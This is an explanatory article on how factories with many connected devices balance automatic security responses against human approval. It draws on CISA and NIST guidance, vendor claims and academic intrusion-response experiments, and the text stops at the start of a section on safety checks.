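# Human oversight of automated security in factories with more devices than people can supervise

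## Factory networks, security decisions and the people who make them

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Examples are the controller behind a welding robot, the temperature sensors in a paint oven and the badge reader at a gate. Engineers distinguish it from information technology (IT), the office systems that handle email, orders and payroll. Software now does a good part of the work of defending both against intruders. In a factory, though, a defensive action can halt a production line or put a worker at risk, and a large factory has far more devices than its security staff can watch one by one. Human oversight of automated security concerns what software may do by itself under those conditions and how people keep real authority over it.

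This section uses an imagined car parts plant as an example. Presses stamp suspension arms from sheet steel, robots weld them, and a conveyor carries them through a paint line and an oven. The plant has 20,000 connected devices, most of them ordinary equipment such as sensors, motor drives, cameras and barcode scanners. It has three analysts, who judge security alerts and decide how to respond. These assumed numbers work out at nearly 6,700 devices per analyst. The operators, who run production, and the control engineers, who program the machines, have other jobs.

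### From a screen to a motor

Suppose an operator wants the paint-line conveyor to run more slowly. She enters a new speed on her screen, called a human-machine interface. The screen sends the number over the network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and controls motors, valves and other equipment. The PLC compares the new target with the speed reported by a sensor on the conveyor, works out a correction and sends it to the motor's drive. The sensor then measures the speed again, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this cycle a control loop and gives the time for one pass as anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

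No person takes part in the individual corrections. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet such timing requirements reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary, but the same list of design considerations describes human oversight and control as essential in most safety-critical operations. In production, factories have long handled this tension by having the machine make the fast, repetitive corrections while a person sets the target and can stop the line, but the division of labour in security is less settled.

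An intruder can interfere with the loop by changing the commands or the alarm thresholds, or by feeding false readings to the operator's screen. False readings can hide the intruder's changes or lead the operator to take a harmful action. They matter for oversight generally because a person who supervises through a screen knows only what it shows.

Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment by its distance from the physical process, using a scheme called the Purdue model. The levels below follow the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

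| Level | What sits there | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The conveyor motor and its speed sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or cell | The operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Production scheduling, the store of past process data |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, orders, payroll |

The lower the level, the more directly a mistake affects machinery and people. NIST advises plants to set their firewalls so that a Level 4 device cannot communicate directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. In many plants, traffic between the office and the factory floor has to pass through a buffer network called a "demilitarised zone".

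### What an office can do and a factory cannot

When an office computer behaves oddly, the help desk restarts it or disconnects it from the network before investigating. Either step is more serious on a production line. According to NIST, rebooting is an acceptable response in IT but often not in operational technology (OT), where staff must plan outages days or weeks ahead. Restarting a conveyor's programmable logic controller (PLC) in the middle of a shift, for example, may stop the conveyor with a batch of parts still in the oven.

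Factory equipment also stays in service much longer. NIST puts the lifetime of typical IT components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes more. A controller from 2012 may run an operating system whose maker no longer issues fixes. It may lack the memory for security software, or be unable to encrypt its traffic or log errors. Even if a device can run a security tool, the supplier's service agreement may forbid third-party tools. So the analysts often cannot fix a vulnerable device and have to protect the network around it.

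Physical safety takes priority over security. CISA distinguishes safety, which concerns physical harm to people and property, from security, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. The two usually align, since an intruder in a press controller threatens both, but they can conflict. A password lock that keeps a stranger off the operator's screen will also delay an operator who needs to stop a press quickly. NIST's rule for such conflicts is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

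One difference favours the defender. Factory traffic is repetitive, with the same PLC sending the same kind of reading to the same screen all day, so unusual messages stand out better than they would on an office network. (These comparisons come from the 2023 edition of the guide. With NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), the institute began a revision in January 2026.)

### Four kinds of security decision

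Routine upkeep covers updates, certificates and access rights. A certificate is a digital credential that a device uses to prove its identity to other devices, and it expires. If nobody renews the one on the paint line's network gateway, other machines may refuse its messages, and the line can stop without an attack. Installing an update carries its own risk, because the new software may break something. NIST advises plants to test patches on a separate system where they can, install them in scheduled maintenance windows and have a recovery plan ready. With 20,000 devices, upkeep becomes a steady stream of small choices, such as whether to install an update in Sunday's window or wait a month, and whether to let the robot supplier keep its remote access for another week.

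Detection means deciding which events deserve an alert, a single warning from a detection tool. For example, a plant must decide whether a tool should raise an alert when a PLC in the welding shop exchanges messages with a camera it has never contacted before. People make these decisions in advance rather than event by event, when they set a threshold or choose the data from which a tool learns what is normal. The tool then applies their decisions to everything that crosses the network. NIST suggests that plants may need to begin by only listening, so that they know the normal state of the network before looking for departures from it. Encryption complicates detection because a tool that cannot read a message may raise a false alarm or miss an attack.

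Most people picture judging alerts when they think of a security analyst's work. The analyst groups alerts that seem to belong to one event into a case, then decides whether the case is an attack, a fault or legitimate work. For example, three alerts from the press shop on a Saturday may turn out to be a technician replacing a failed drive. To decide, the analyst often needs information that isn't in the network data, such as an entry in a maintenance calendar or something the shift supervisor knows.

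A security response changes something in the plant. An analyst can block a connection, isolate a device, disable an account or ask the operators to bring a line to a controlled stop. A response is automatic when software carries it out without waiting for a person. Intrusion-prevention tools, which block suspicious traffic by themselves, are a common example. NIST advises plants to consider how blocking might affect production before they deploy one. In some cases, it suggests placing the tool higher in the network, for instance at the buffer network between office and factory, where a wrong block is less likely to disturb the equipment.

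Among mistakes in these four kinds of work, a bad update or a wrong block affects the equipment directly, while a missed alert or a misjudged case does harm only through what people or software then do or fail to do. This leaves some chance of catching a missed alert or misjudged case before it causes harm.

### Rules, models and agents

"Automation" covers very different kinds of software, and how far a plant can trust software to act alone depends partly on which kind it is.

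Fixed-rule automation does what an engineer wrote down. Examples include a firewall rule that refuses every connection from Level 4 to Level 2 and most of the programming inside PLCs. CISA also includes safety systems that shut equipment down when a reading crosses a set limit. An engineer can read and test a rule before it goes live, but the rule covers only the situations the engineer thought of.

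A machine-learning detector instead learns the plant's ordinary traffic from data and flags departures from it, including some that nobody would have known to write a rule for. Predictive models of this kind are typical of Levels 0 to 3, according to CISA, and some modern PLCs run small ones. These models have two weaknesses that rules mostly lack. They become less accurate when the plant's traffic changes, for example because it starts making a new part, a problem known as drift. An engineer may also be unable to find out why the model scored one event as suspicious but not another.

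The newest security tools are agents built on language models. A language model is a machine-learning model that generates replies to requests in ordinary language. An agent is software that uses such a model to choose and carry out the steps of a task, using the tools its owners have connected. In response to an alert, an agent might look up a device's owner, search the logs, draft a report and, if it has permission, block the connection. CISA finds language models mainly at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the factory network. It warns that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. Developers also usually build some randomness into the models' output, so the same alert may get different responses at different times, which makes it harder for a plant to test a response before relying on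 it. Blocking a laptop is a security decision, so CISA's warning doesn't strictly cover it, but on a factory floor a security decision can quickly become a safety decision.

Vendors often blur "automated" and "autonomous". *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes the distinction from robotics, where an automated system carries out predefined tasks, such as repeating one weld, while an autonomous system adapts its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers never programmed. By that test, a rule that disables an account after ten failed logins is automated. An agent that links the account, a laptop and an odd file to one intrusion, then devises a countermeasure nobody had listed, is autonomous to that extent. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for Alias Robotics, a firm that develops security agents, worries that buyers who mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one will cut back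 supervision just where they need it.

He also does not count a system as fully autonomous if any person holds a veto. For a factory, it seems more useful to ask separately how the software arrives at an action and whether anyone has to approve it, because the simple login rule may run unsupervised for years while the plant can make the sophisticated agent wait for permission every time.

### One alert about a laptop

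*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. An earlier and very influential scale had ranked automation in a single series of ten levels, which can suggest that more automation always means a smaller role for people. The 2000 model divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree.

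At ten past two on a Tuesday night in the example plant, a laptop that control engineers use for programming connects to the conveyor's PLC and starts sending it a new program. The laptop has never done this at such an hour, and the detection tool raises an alert.

| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The analyst pulls the network logs and phones the night shift to ask who has the laptop | Software collects the logs, the laptop's owner and the maintenance calendar |
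| Analysing it | She compares the session with earlier ones and forms a view | Software scores the session and groups it with related alerts into a case |
| Choosing an action | She weighs cutting the connection against letting it run | Software selects "cut the connection" |
| Carrying it out | She asks a technician to unplug the cable | Software blocks the laptop at the network switch |

The plant can combine columns. It could have software gather and analyse the data, let the analyst choose what to do, and have software carry out her choice, so that one click cuts the laptop off within a second. The analyst makes the decision, but she bases it on what the software shows her. If the summary omits the maintenance ticket that explains the visit, she will probably cut off a colleague halfway through an update, which may leave the PLC with a program that does not run. If the summary wrongly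 attaches a ticket, she lets an intruder finish his work. Phoning the night shift might prevent either mistake, and so might checking the controller itself. Many PLCs have a physical key, which NIST wants left in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them, and from its position she could tell whether a person at the machine was expecting the session.

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it. In this arrangement, the analyst has gone from investigating to checking an automated investigation, which may not be easier.

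### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss oversight describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", a term related to the engineer's control loop. In NIST's example of a human in the loop, a sensor reports high temperature in a server room, and a spare air conditioner stays off until staff switch it on.

With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. The software proposes cutting off the laptop, which stays connected until the analyst agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. The software cuts off the laptop before the analyst opens the alert, and she can restore the connection. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without routine supervision, within limits that people set beforehand. The plant's managers might have agreed that the software should cut off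 any unscheduled programming session between midnight and 5 a.m., with nobody looking at individual cases until the monthly review.

Writers use "human in the loop" differently. Mayoral-Vilches counts a human as in the loop if they can veto an action or even just review it afterwards, so his definition would include much on-the-loop supervision. CISA also uses the term broadly, for arrangements that involve operators and engineers in decisions. It advises plants to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and cautions that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

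The three terms describe how a plant has designed its system, which may differ from how the system is running at ten past two. If the only analyst on call is asleep, a system with a human on the loop runs with the human out of the loop until she wakes up. If she approves every proposal within two seconds, she is in the loop in name only. Oversight is meaningful when the people doing it have the information, time, skill and power to change the outcome.

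Three analysts cannot give that kind of attention to every decision in a plant with 20,000 devices. Hardly anyone would want them to spend it on certificate renewals, or would let a language model stop the presses because of one odd log entry. The laptop falls between these cases, as does much ordinary security work. The four main positions on this middle ground differ on which decisions a machine may complete without a person.

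## The case for human approval of every action that touches production

The most cautious of the four positions requires a person to approve any security action that could disturb production. Software may still watch the network, group the alerts and recommend a response. In the example plant, the rule would cover isolating the conveyor's PLC, disabling an account that the welding robots use and changing the firewall between the office and the factory floor. Software could still quarantine a suspicious email in the payroll office without approval, since a mistake there would not stop any machinery.

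### Why ask a person

A detection tool works from network messages, so it may have no record that a technician is standing beside the paint oven with a laptop, or that the robots are running empty for a test. NIST warns that behaviour which looks like an intrusion may be normal in OT, and says that OT security staff must help interpret the alerts. If a whole shift shares one login, the logs also can't show who sent a command, but a supervisor can walk over and ask. Connecting the tool to the maintenance calendar would help, although factories often depart from what was planned.

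The harm from a wrong action may also outlast the action. An analyst can unblock a controller in seconds, but if the conveyor has stopped with parts in the oven, the parts may be scrap. Switching equipment off is not always safe either. NIST describes a valve that fails closed and interferes with cooling, and notes that cutting the power to some OT may be impossible or unwise. In Help Net Security's interview *Stop fixing OT security with IT thinking* (2026), Ejona Preçi, head of information security at the manufacturer Lindal Group, says that downtime is inconvenient in IT but paralyses the business in manufacturing, sometimes completely.

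Another argument for approval rests on responsibility. CISA and its partner agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", their term for physical safety. That alone doesn't mean a person must approve each action. An engineer is responsible for the guard she designs for a press, and the guard stops the press without her approval. The argument also needs the premise that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a decision they had no chance to refuse. This seems right for a one-off judgement by software, such as isolating the oven's controller because a model gave one event a high score, but it is less convincing for a fixed rule that an engineer has tested and signed.

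Approving actions may also keep people competent. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and it lists practice for emergencies among the benefits of human oversight. An engineer who has reviewed a few proposed actions every week will know the factory network better when the tool fails than one who has only read monthly reports.

### What the December 2025 guidance advises

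The *Principles* that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 are the main official support for this position. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. They worry that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some control processes, although people usually cite speed as a reason to automate.

The agencies warn about using language models for safety decisions because the models are unreliable. An approval step does not remove the danger, because a sensor reading invented by a model can mislead the approver just as it can mislead an operator. So CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against an independent source, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what they can see and hear themselves.

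The agencies prefer plants to push data out of the OT network to wherever the AI runs, rather than give it standing access to that network. They suggest one-way transfers for data that has to reach the business network. This way, an intruder who takes over the AI system doesn't gain a permanent path to the controllers. An AI tool that only receives copies of the plant's data can only recommend blocking the conveyor's PLC, so someone else has to do it. To let the AI respond automatically, the plant would have to build and defend a path back into the OT network.

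Finally, CISA wants every process that uses AI to have a way of reverting to conventional automation or manual work. Plants should set performance thresholds below which they stop relying on the AI, and their safety and incident plans should include steps for bypassing or replacing it. They should also agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, and the plant should control when that happens. Reverting to manual work only helps if somebody on the shift still knows how to do it.

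### How far the guidance goes

The agencies do not call for a person to approve every action, and following their guidance is voluntary. NSA (2025), the American intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, asks in its own summary for a human in the loop in "critical decisions", which leaves each plant to work out which decisions are critical.

The text also distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. For passive systems, CISA suggests feeding the recommendations into the plant's existing change management, the procedure engineers already use to vet modifications, which is close to approving each action. For AI that actively updates control logic, the agencies urge caution but refer to "intervention points", which a plant can create with safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. An intervention point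 might be a temperature limit at which the AI has to stop and wait for an engineer. Below that limit, it could make many changes without individual approval.

The agencies' table of the Purdue levels includes "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" as an example at Levels 4 and 5, the business networks. They don't explain what such a defence may do without human approval. It could mean software that blocks an office computer before an intruder reaches the factory, which would be compatible with requiring human approval at the lower levels. But the phrase includes OT systems, so the document is hard to read as a ban on automatic response.

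The guidance is also mostly about other uses of AI. Its longer examples concern predicting when a generator will fail and scheduling maintenance, and it is written for owners of critical infrastructure, which may not include a car parts plant. Applying it to a blocked laptop takes some inference. CISA acknowledges contributions from security and networking vendors, including Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, along with BP and some Australian infrastructure organisations. Vendors have an interest in selling automation, so the cautious passages probably did not come from them, but the acknowledgement does not show who influenced what.

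### What NIST advises on automatic response

NIST's OT guide, which private companies may also follow voluntarily, is more specific. It advises plants to configure anti-malware tools to disturb equipment as little as possible, for example through "notification rather than quarantine", where the tool reports an infected file but leaves it in place. Even after an anomaly, plants should schedule any shutdown or restart around operations. If containing an intrusion means stopping a process or cutting a connection, staff should understand the effects and tell the people concerned.

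NIST does not rule out automatic response, though. The guide recommends sets of security measures for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The high-impact set includes an automated response to integrity violations, meaning unauthorised changes to software or information, with the same caution about restarts. The moderate and high sets both include "automated incident handling processes", but this is weak evidence that NIST wants machines to isolate equipment. The term could cover software that only helps staff manage an incident, and NIST notes that incident-tracking tools typically sit outside the OT network.

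The approval rule is harder to apply at remote sites with no permanent staff. NIST suggests that systems at these sites may need a way to limit damage until people arrive, such as remote shutdown or disconnection. A person can still make that decision from elsewhere, provided that someone is available and the connection works.

### An approval, step by step

Suppose a maintenance computer in the example plant starts sending new temperature settings to the paint oven's PLC. Until now, the computer has only read temperatures. The detection tool raises an alert and proposes a response.

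| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Block all traffic between the maintenance computer and the oven's PLC |
| Reasons | The computer has never changed a setting on this PLC, and someone logged in to it from outside the plant 11 minutes ago |
| Risks | The operator's screen gets the oven's airflow readings through the same computer and would lose them |
| Reversal | Remove the block, which takes less than a minute |

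Timo Lindfors, head of the networking business at the IT company Advania, told the Finnish technology site ETN that before people act on an AI's proposal, they want to know what it would do, why, and what the risks are. He particularly stressed having a plan to reverse the change before anyone makes it.

An analyst reads the proposal and calls the control engineer responsible for the paint line, who checks the state of production. The oven holds a batch that needs another 12 minutes. Blocking the computer would hide the airflow readings, so the operator would not see a slowdown in the fans that carry away solvent vapour. Nobody in maintenance knows about the outside login. The engineer therefore changes the proposal so that the analyst cuts off the outside login at once, the operator resets the temperature by hand and checks it on the oven's own gauge, and the block on the computer waits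 until the oven is empty.

Lindfors told ETN that in many critical environments, a second expert has to check a change before it is approved, even when a person proposed it. He thinks AI needs an equivalent control. In the example, the plant requires two signatures for the oven, so the shift supervisor reads the amended plan and signs. Staff can then carry out the plan themselves or hand it to the software.

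Finally, the analyst records the original proposal, the engineer's changes, both signatures and the result. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity, an investigator reading the logs later might not be able to tell whether the analyst or the software had imposed the block.

The procedure helped here because the engineer could do more than accept or refuse. With only those two options, she would have had to either leave the oven unwatched or let an intruder keep access to it.

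### Current practice

Human approval appears to be the norm in Finland. Advania's recent survey of OT networks found that AI still has a very small independent role in running them, according to ETN. Companies let AI help with monitoring, finding problems and planning changes, but want people to keep making the decisions. Lindfors knew of no Finnish OT network in which AI made changes without human approval.

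This evidence is useful but fairly thin. ETN gives no sample size or percentages for the survey, and Lindfors can only speak for the networks he knows. Advania also sells OT security, in partnership with Nozomi Networks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Lindfors was also talking about AI, so his remark would still be true if a Finnish plant had an old intrusion-prevention tool that could block traffic under fixed rules without approval.

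Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, surveyed 54 Finnish organisations, and 90% of respondents used AI, according to the survey's appendix, *Liite* (2026). Of those, 92% used it for non-critical purposes and only 29% for purposes critical to their core business. Traficom calls the results indicative, and they cover all kinds of AI, but the caution about critical uses fits what Lindfors describes.

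Few companies elsewhere use AI agents for OT security, either. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 5.0% of survey respondents had agents in production for OT security, and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.) Nozomi and another vendor, BlastWave, sponsored the survey. The figures don't show how many of the agents need approval before they act. Adoption may be low because companies are cautious, or just because the products are new.

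The approval rule works only if a plant knows which actions touch production. In the same survey, just 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect equipment, safety systems or the running of the plant. It isn't obvious which actions touch production, because the factory may depend on office systems. NIST notes that an incident on the IT network can lead to a disconnection or shutdown in OT. If software isolates the order server in the example plant's office, the presses may run out of scheduled work by the afternoon, even though nobody has touched a controller.

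Lindfors himself does not expect everything to keep needing approval. He told ETN that companies would begin by giving AI only tasks whose possible harm they can manage, and would loosen the limits as those tasks went well. Later, the AI might simulate a change before making it, and monitoring might catch a mistake so that another AI could restore the network. On this view, approval is the right rule for systems that have not yet proved trustworthy. Someone who thinks that people must always be individually accountable for actions on dangerous equipment would not accept loosening the rule in this way.

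### Too late, or too routine

The main objection is that approval may come after the damage or become a habit. Some attacks spread faster than an engineer can answer the phone, and people may start clicking "yes" without checking. Supporters can reply that both problems call for more staff and better preparation. They can add that a plant which cannot find anyone to judge an action on its oven has a staffing problem, which software would hide without solving.

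They can add that many intruders are in no hurry. Preçi told Help Net Security that state-backed attackers may enter through a stale maintenance account, then stay silent while they watch how the systems behave and map the network. If an intruder has been inside for months, taking ten minutes to check the oven does little harm. This argument does not apply to an attacker who has already begun changing settings.

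Preparation can also give people more time to respond. NIST suggests setting alert thresholds to allow for the expected response time, so that a temperature alarm sounds early enough for someone to reach the equipment before it overheats. It also recommends response plans that name on-call OT staff, operations managers and safety personnel, and suggests arranging outside help in advance. An engineer who already knows which connections the oven can lose, and for how long, will decide much faster than one who has to find out during the attack.

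Staffing is expensive, however. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness, and the example plant has three. Requiring a second signature at night would mean having another person on duty or on call, and both would need to know the equipment. The plant could share analysts with other sites or pay an outside firm, but those people would have to phone someone beside the oven to learn what was inside.

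## The case for automatic response with people supervising

A plant that cannot staff an approval desk around the clock can let software act first and have people supervise it. This puts the human on the loop. For example, the software cuts off the laptop at ten past two and the analyst reviews the block afterwards. People would still decide what the software is for, which devices it may act on and when to switch it off.

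### An older idea from IBM

The argument predates today's AI tools by two decades. In 2001, IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. That year Paul Horn, its head of research, gave a speech introducing the idea of autonomic computing, which he named after the autonomic nervous system because it regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003), both IBM researchers, described systems that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. They expected systems to become too complex for even the most skilled staff to manage, so that nobody could respond in time to rapidly changing demands.

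In Kephart and Chess's design, each device or piece of software has a manager program that repeatedly monitors it, analyses the results, plans a change and carries the change out. For the gateway on the paint line, the manager might detect that a certificate expires in nine days, work out which machines depend on it, plan a renewal for Sunday's maintenance window, then install the new certificate and check that the machines still connect. Kephart and Chess wanted the same loop to handle security, which they called self-protection. The software would defend the system against attacks and use early warnings to act before trouble spread.

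They expected people to hand over control gradually. Software would first collect information and later suggest actions. As the technology improved and people came to trust it, the software would make and carry out the lower-level decisions, leaving people with fewer and broader ones. Lindfors expects much the same progression in Finnish OT networks.

Kephart and Chess also warned that self-managing systems would reduce human error overall but magnify the effect of any mistake people made in setting the goals, and that such mistakes would be hard to trace. Suppose the example plant tells its software to keep unknown devices off the welding network, and nobody remembers that the robot supplier's technicians bring their own laptops. A human guard who blocked one technician would be corrected by a phone call, but the software would block every technician on every visit until someone found the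 faulty instruction. An attacker who could rewrite the goals would have the same magnified effect.

Factories produce many harmless anomalies. Chess, Palmer and White also say in *Security in an autonomic computing environment* that self-protection depends on reacting correctly to everything from harmless anomalies to outright attacks.

### Why act before asking

Supporters now add that attackers use automation too. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), security practitioners say that language models help intruders understand unfamiliar industrial equipment. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint said that studying one organisation's unusual system might now take an attacker "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", so it no longer matters if what the attacker learns is useless anywhere else. Doc McConnell, a former branch chief at CISA,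 expects AI to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks. The security company Dragos reported that in January 2026 an intruder in the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Anthropic's Claude model to explore the network and identify an industrial gateway.

These accounts mostly concern the resources needed to prepare an attack. They give the example plant good reason to expect more intruders, including less skilled ones, but they don't establish that an intruder who gets in will finish within seconds. The patient attackers Preçi described would still leave time for a phone call. Speed matters most once someone starts sending commands to a PLC, because it may carry them out before an analyst has read the alert.

 

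Staff shortages are a broader argument for automatic response than speed is. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (2021) describes detection tools with such high false-alarm rates that many alerts get no response, which lets patient intruders spread. For those alerts, the realistic alternative to an automatic response is no response. But if analysts ignore alerts because most are false, software that acts on the same alerts will mostly act against uncompromised devices. The plant then needs better detection, or actions so mild that a mistaken one does little harm.

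An early response can be milder than a late one. When an intruder on a maintenance computer begins probing the welding network, software can block the probes and leave the computer's other traffic alone. An hour later, the intruder may hold passwords for four robot controllers, and the plant may have to isolate the whole welding cell. Supporters accept some unnecessary small blocks to avoid isolating a whole cell.

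### A commercial version

Darktrace sells a product of this kind. In *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks*, Cox-Robinson (2024), a product director at the company, explains that the software learns the normal behaviour of a customer's network and devices. When something departs from that behaviour, the software "severs only the anomalous or risky behaviors" and lets the device continue its other work.

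A narrower block would have helped with the paint oven, where blocking all the maintenance computer's traffic would have hidden the airflow readings from the operator. It would have stopped the new temperature settings and let the readings through, but only if the software could tell the two kinds of message apart. It would still have been a mistake if a control engineer had sent the new settings for good reason.

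Customers can also choose whether the software acts fully autonomously or waits for a person to confirm each action. They can set this for a single device, a type of device or a subnet (a section of the network). The example plant might let the software act alone on cameras and barcode scanners, with a human on the loop, but put a human in the loop for PLCs by requiring confirmation.

All this is a vendor's account of its own product. Cox-Robinson claims that the product gives security teams more time and reduces downtime, but supplies no measurements and cites no independent test of the blocking. A convincing test would run for months in working factories and count how many legitimate connections the software cut, how long each stayed cut and how many real intrusions it stopped. Unusual behaviour can also be legitimate, as when an operator uses a backup screen for the first time during an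 emergency.

In November 2026, Darktrace announced a connector that lets customers' AI assistants search its security data and take certain actions. In the announcement, the company advised customers to keep human oversight of actions that could cause disruption.

### How the KTH defender works

Academic studies give more detail on how such software chooses an action. For *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a small imitation plant at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, and trained software to defend it. The plant has two water tanks, each with its own PLC. Three supervisory computers, or hosts, can control the tanks: two operator screens and an engineering workstation. The intruder starts in the office network and tries to reach the tanks.

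Every 30 seconds, the defending software receives six packet counts as a measure of network traffic. One covers traffic between the sections of the network, three cover traffic between each host and the office, and two cover traffic between each PLC and the supervisory network. The software then either does nothing or resets one host, one tank process, or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its passwords and network address. This removes the intruder but may interrupt production.

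To tamper with a tank, the intruder has to discover a host, scan it, break into it and learn how it controls the PLCs. Le and Stadler gave each situation a penalty, and the software tries to keep the total as low as possible.

| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered, or only discovered | 0 per step |
| Host scanned | 0.2 per step |
| Host exploited | 1.5 per step |
| Host inspected | 3.5 per step |
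| Tank process corrupted | 10 per step |
| Resetting one host | 2 |
| Resetting one tank process | 3 |

Resetting all three hosts and both processes therefore costs 12, so the software has a reason to act early and narrowly.

Packet counts don't directly show how far the intruder has got, so the best version of the software estimates this with a particle filter. The filter holds 500 guesses, each a complete description of the hosts, the tanks and the intruder's last move. At every step, it updates the guesses using a model of what the intruder and defender do, then favours those that best fit the new packet counts. If the engineering workstation is exploited in 150 of the 500 guesses, the software puts the chance of that at 0.3.

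### From a belief to a reset

For comparison, Le and Stadler used a simple threshold rule that turns such a belief into an action. The rule multiplies the probability of each stage by that stage's cost and adds the results. It resets a host if the total exceeds 2, the cost of a reset.

Take some assumed probabilities for the engineering workstation. There is a 0.3 chance that it is exploited, a 0.2 chance that it is inspected, and otherwise the intruder has not got far enough to cost anything. The score is

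0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.15,

and the rule leaves the workstation running. New packet counts then raise the chance that it is inspected to 0.5, while the other figure stays the same. The score becomes

0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.2,

and the rule resets it.

For a tank, the rule acts once the chance of corruption passes 30%, because 0.3 × 10 equals the reset penalty of 3. At 31%, it would interrupt a process that was more than twice as likely to be healthy as corrupted. Whether that is sensible depends entirely on the penalties. If the plant's engineers set the reset penalty at 8, the rule would act only above 80%. Whoever fills in the table is deciding how many needless interruptions the plant will accept, even if the penalties look like technical settings.

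The rule is also short-sighted because it compares the penalty for a reset with the harm from a single step. A host that is certainly exploited but not yet inspected scores 1.5, so the rule never resets it, although leaving it alone for two steps does a total harm of 3.

Le and Stadler's main method avoids this through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions repeatedly and shifts towards those that lead to lower total costs. Each training run covered 50,000 attack episodes of 100 steps. At 30 seconds a step, a run would take nearly five years on the imitation plant, so the researchers used a faster simulator, where it took about an hour. To give the simulator realistic traffic, they first ran the imitation plant for 40,000 periods, or 14 days, and recorded packet counts during different attacks.

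### What the results support

The researchers then tested the software in the imitation plant against three kinds of intruder, with 20 episodes for each. One took the shortest route to the tanks, one explored the network first, and one avoided machines that the defender had recently reset. Against all three, the version with the particle filter performed nearly as well overall as a defender that could see the intruder's every move. In the simulator, it also beat the threshold rule. Versions that worked directly from recent packet counts, without the filter, did worse.

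This is encouraging evidence that software can respond sensibly to an intruder it cannot observe directly. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the filter needs a model of how the attacker behaves. The software had such a model when it performed so well, but a real plant would not have one. Le and Stadler did not study how the software would perform against other kinds of attack or on a different network.

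The traffic model is also crude. Le and Stadler calculated that they would need about 100 million measurements to learn how packet counts vary with the full state of the plant and the defender's actions. They had only 40,000, so they had to assume that the counts depend only on what the intruder is doing at the time. The simulator therefore does not model how a reset changes the traffic.

For a factory, the most serious gap is physical safety. Le and Stadler say they have not yet included operational safety constraints. In their table, resetting a process has a cost of 3 whether its tank is half empty or about to overflow. On the paint line, restarting the oven's PLC would likewise have the same cost whether the oven was empty or had a batch inside. The results also give total costs but not the number of needless resets, which a production manager would probably ask about first. Le and Stadler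 plan to use an industrial testbed next, but nobody has yet tried the software on a working plant, let alone one with 20,000 devices.

### Tests with real controllers

In December 2025, Elicha and Lopez published *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems*, which describes a response system for the industrial internet of things (IIoT). They tested it in conditions closer to a factory's, on a testbed at the University of Malaga that imitates an energy plant but contains real industrial devices, including a Siemens PLC. The system applies expert-written rules to the anomalies it recognises and passes the rest to a reinforcement-learning module.

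The system can do nothing, restrict a device's outgoing traffic, restrict traffic in both directions, disable password logins, or stop every program not on an approved list. Each action carries a penalty for the disruption it causes, so the learning module does not just choose the harshest one. The system can also restore a device to its earlier configuration after a waiting period.

The system took about four minutes on average to respond to password guessing, and about 0.8 minutes to respond to a download of malicious software. In another test, an attacker who already had a valid login began copying data out, and the system first responded after half a minute. He undid its firewall changes as fast as it made them. The system then disabled password logins and stopped programs, and the device recovered after about seven minutes. An analyst who had to approve each step would have struggled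 to keep up with him.

In the same tests, however, the detector missed the attacker's initial scans and his later search through the device's files, so the response system did nothing about either. The system also learns from the detector's alerts. It earns a higher reward when no new alert follows an action, so an intruder who merely goes quiet would count as a success. Elicha and Lopez present the system as a first response that gains time for human experts, who must often finish the work.

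### Adding a safety check

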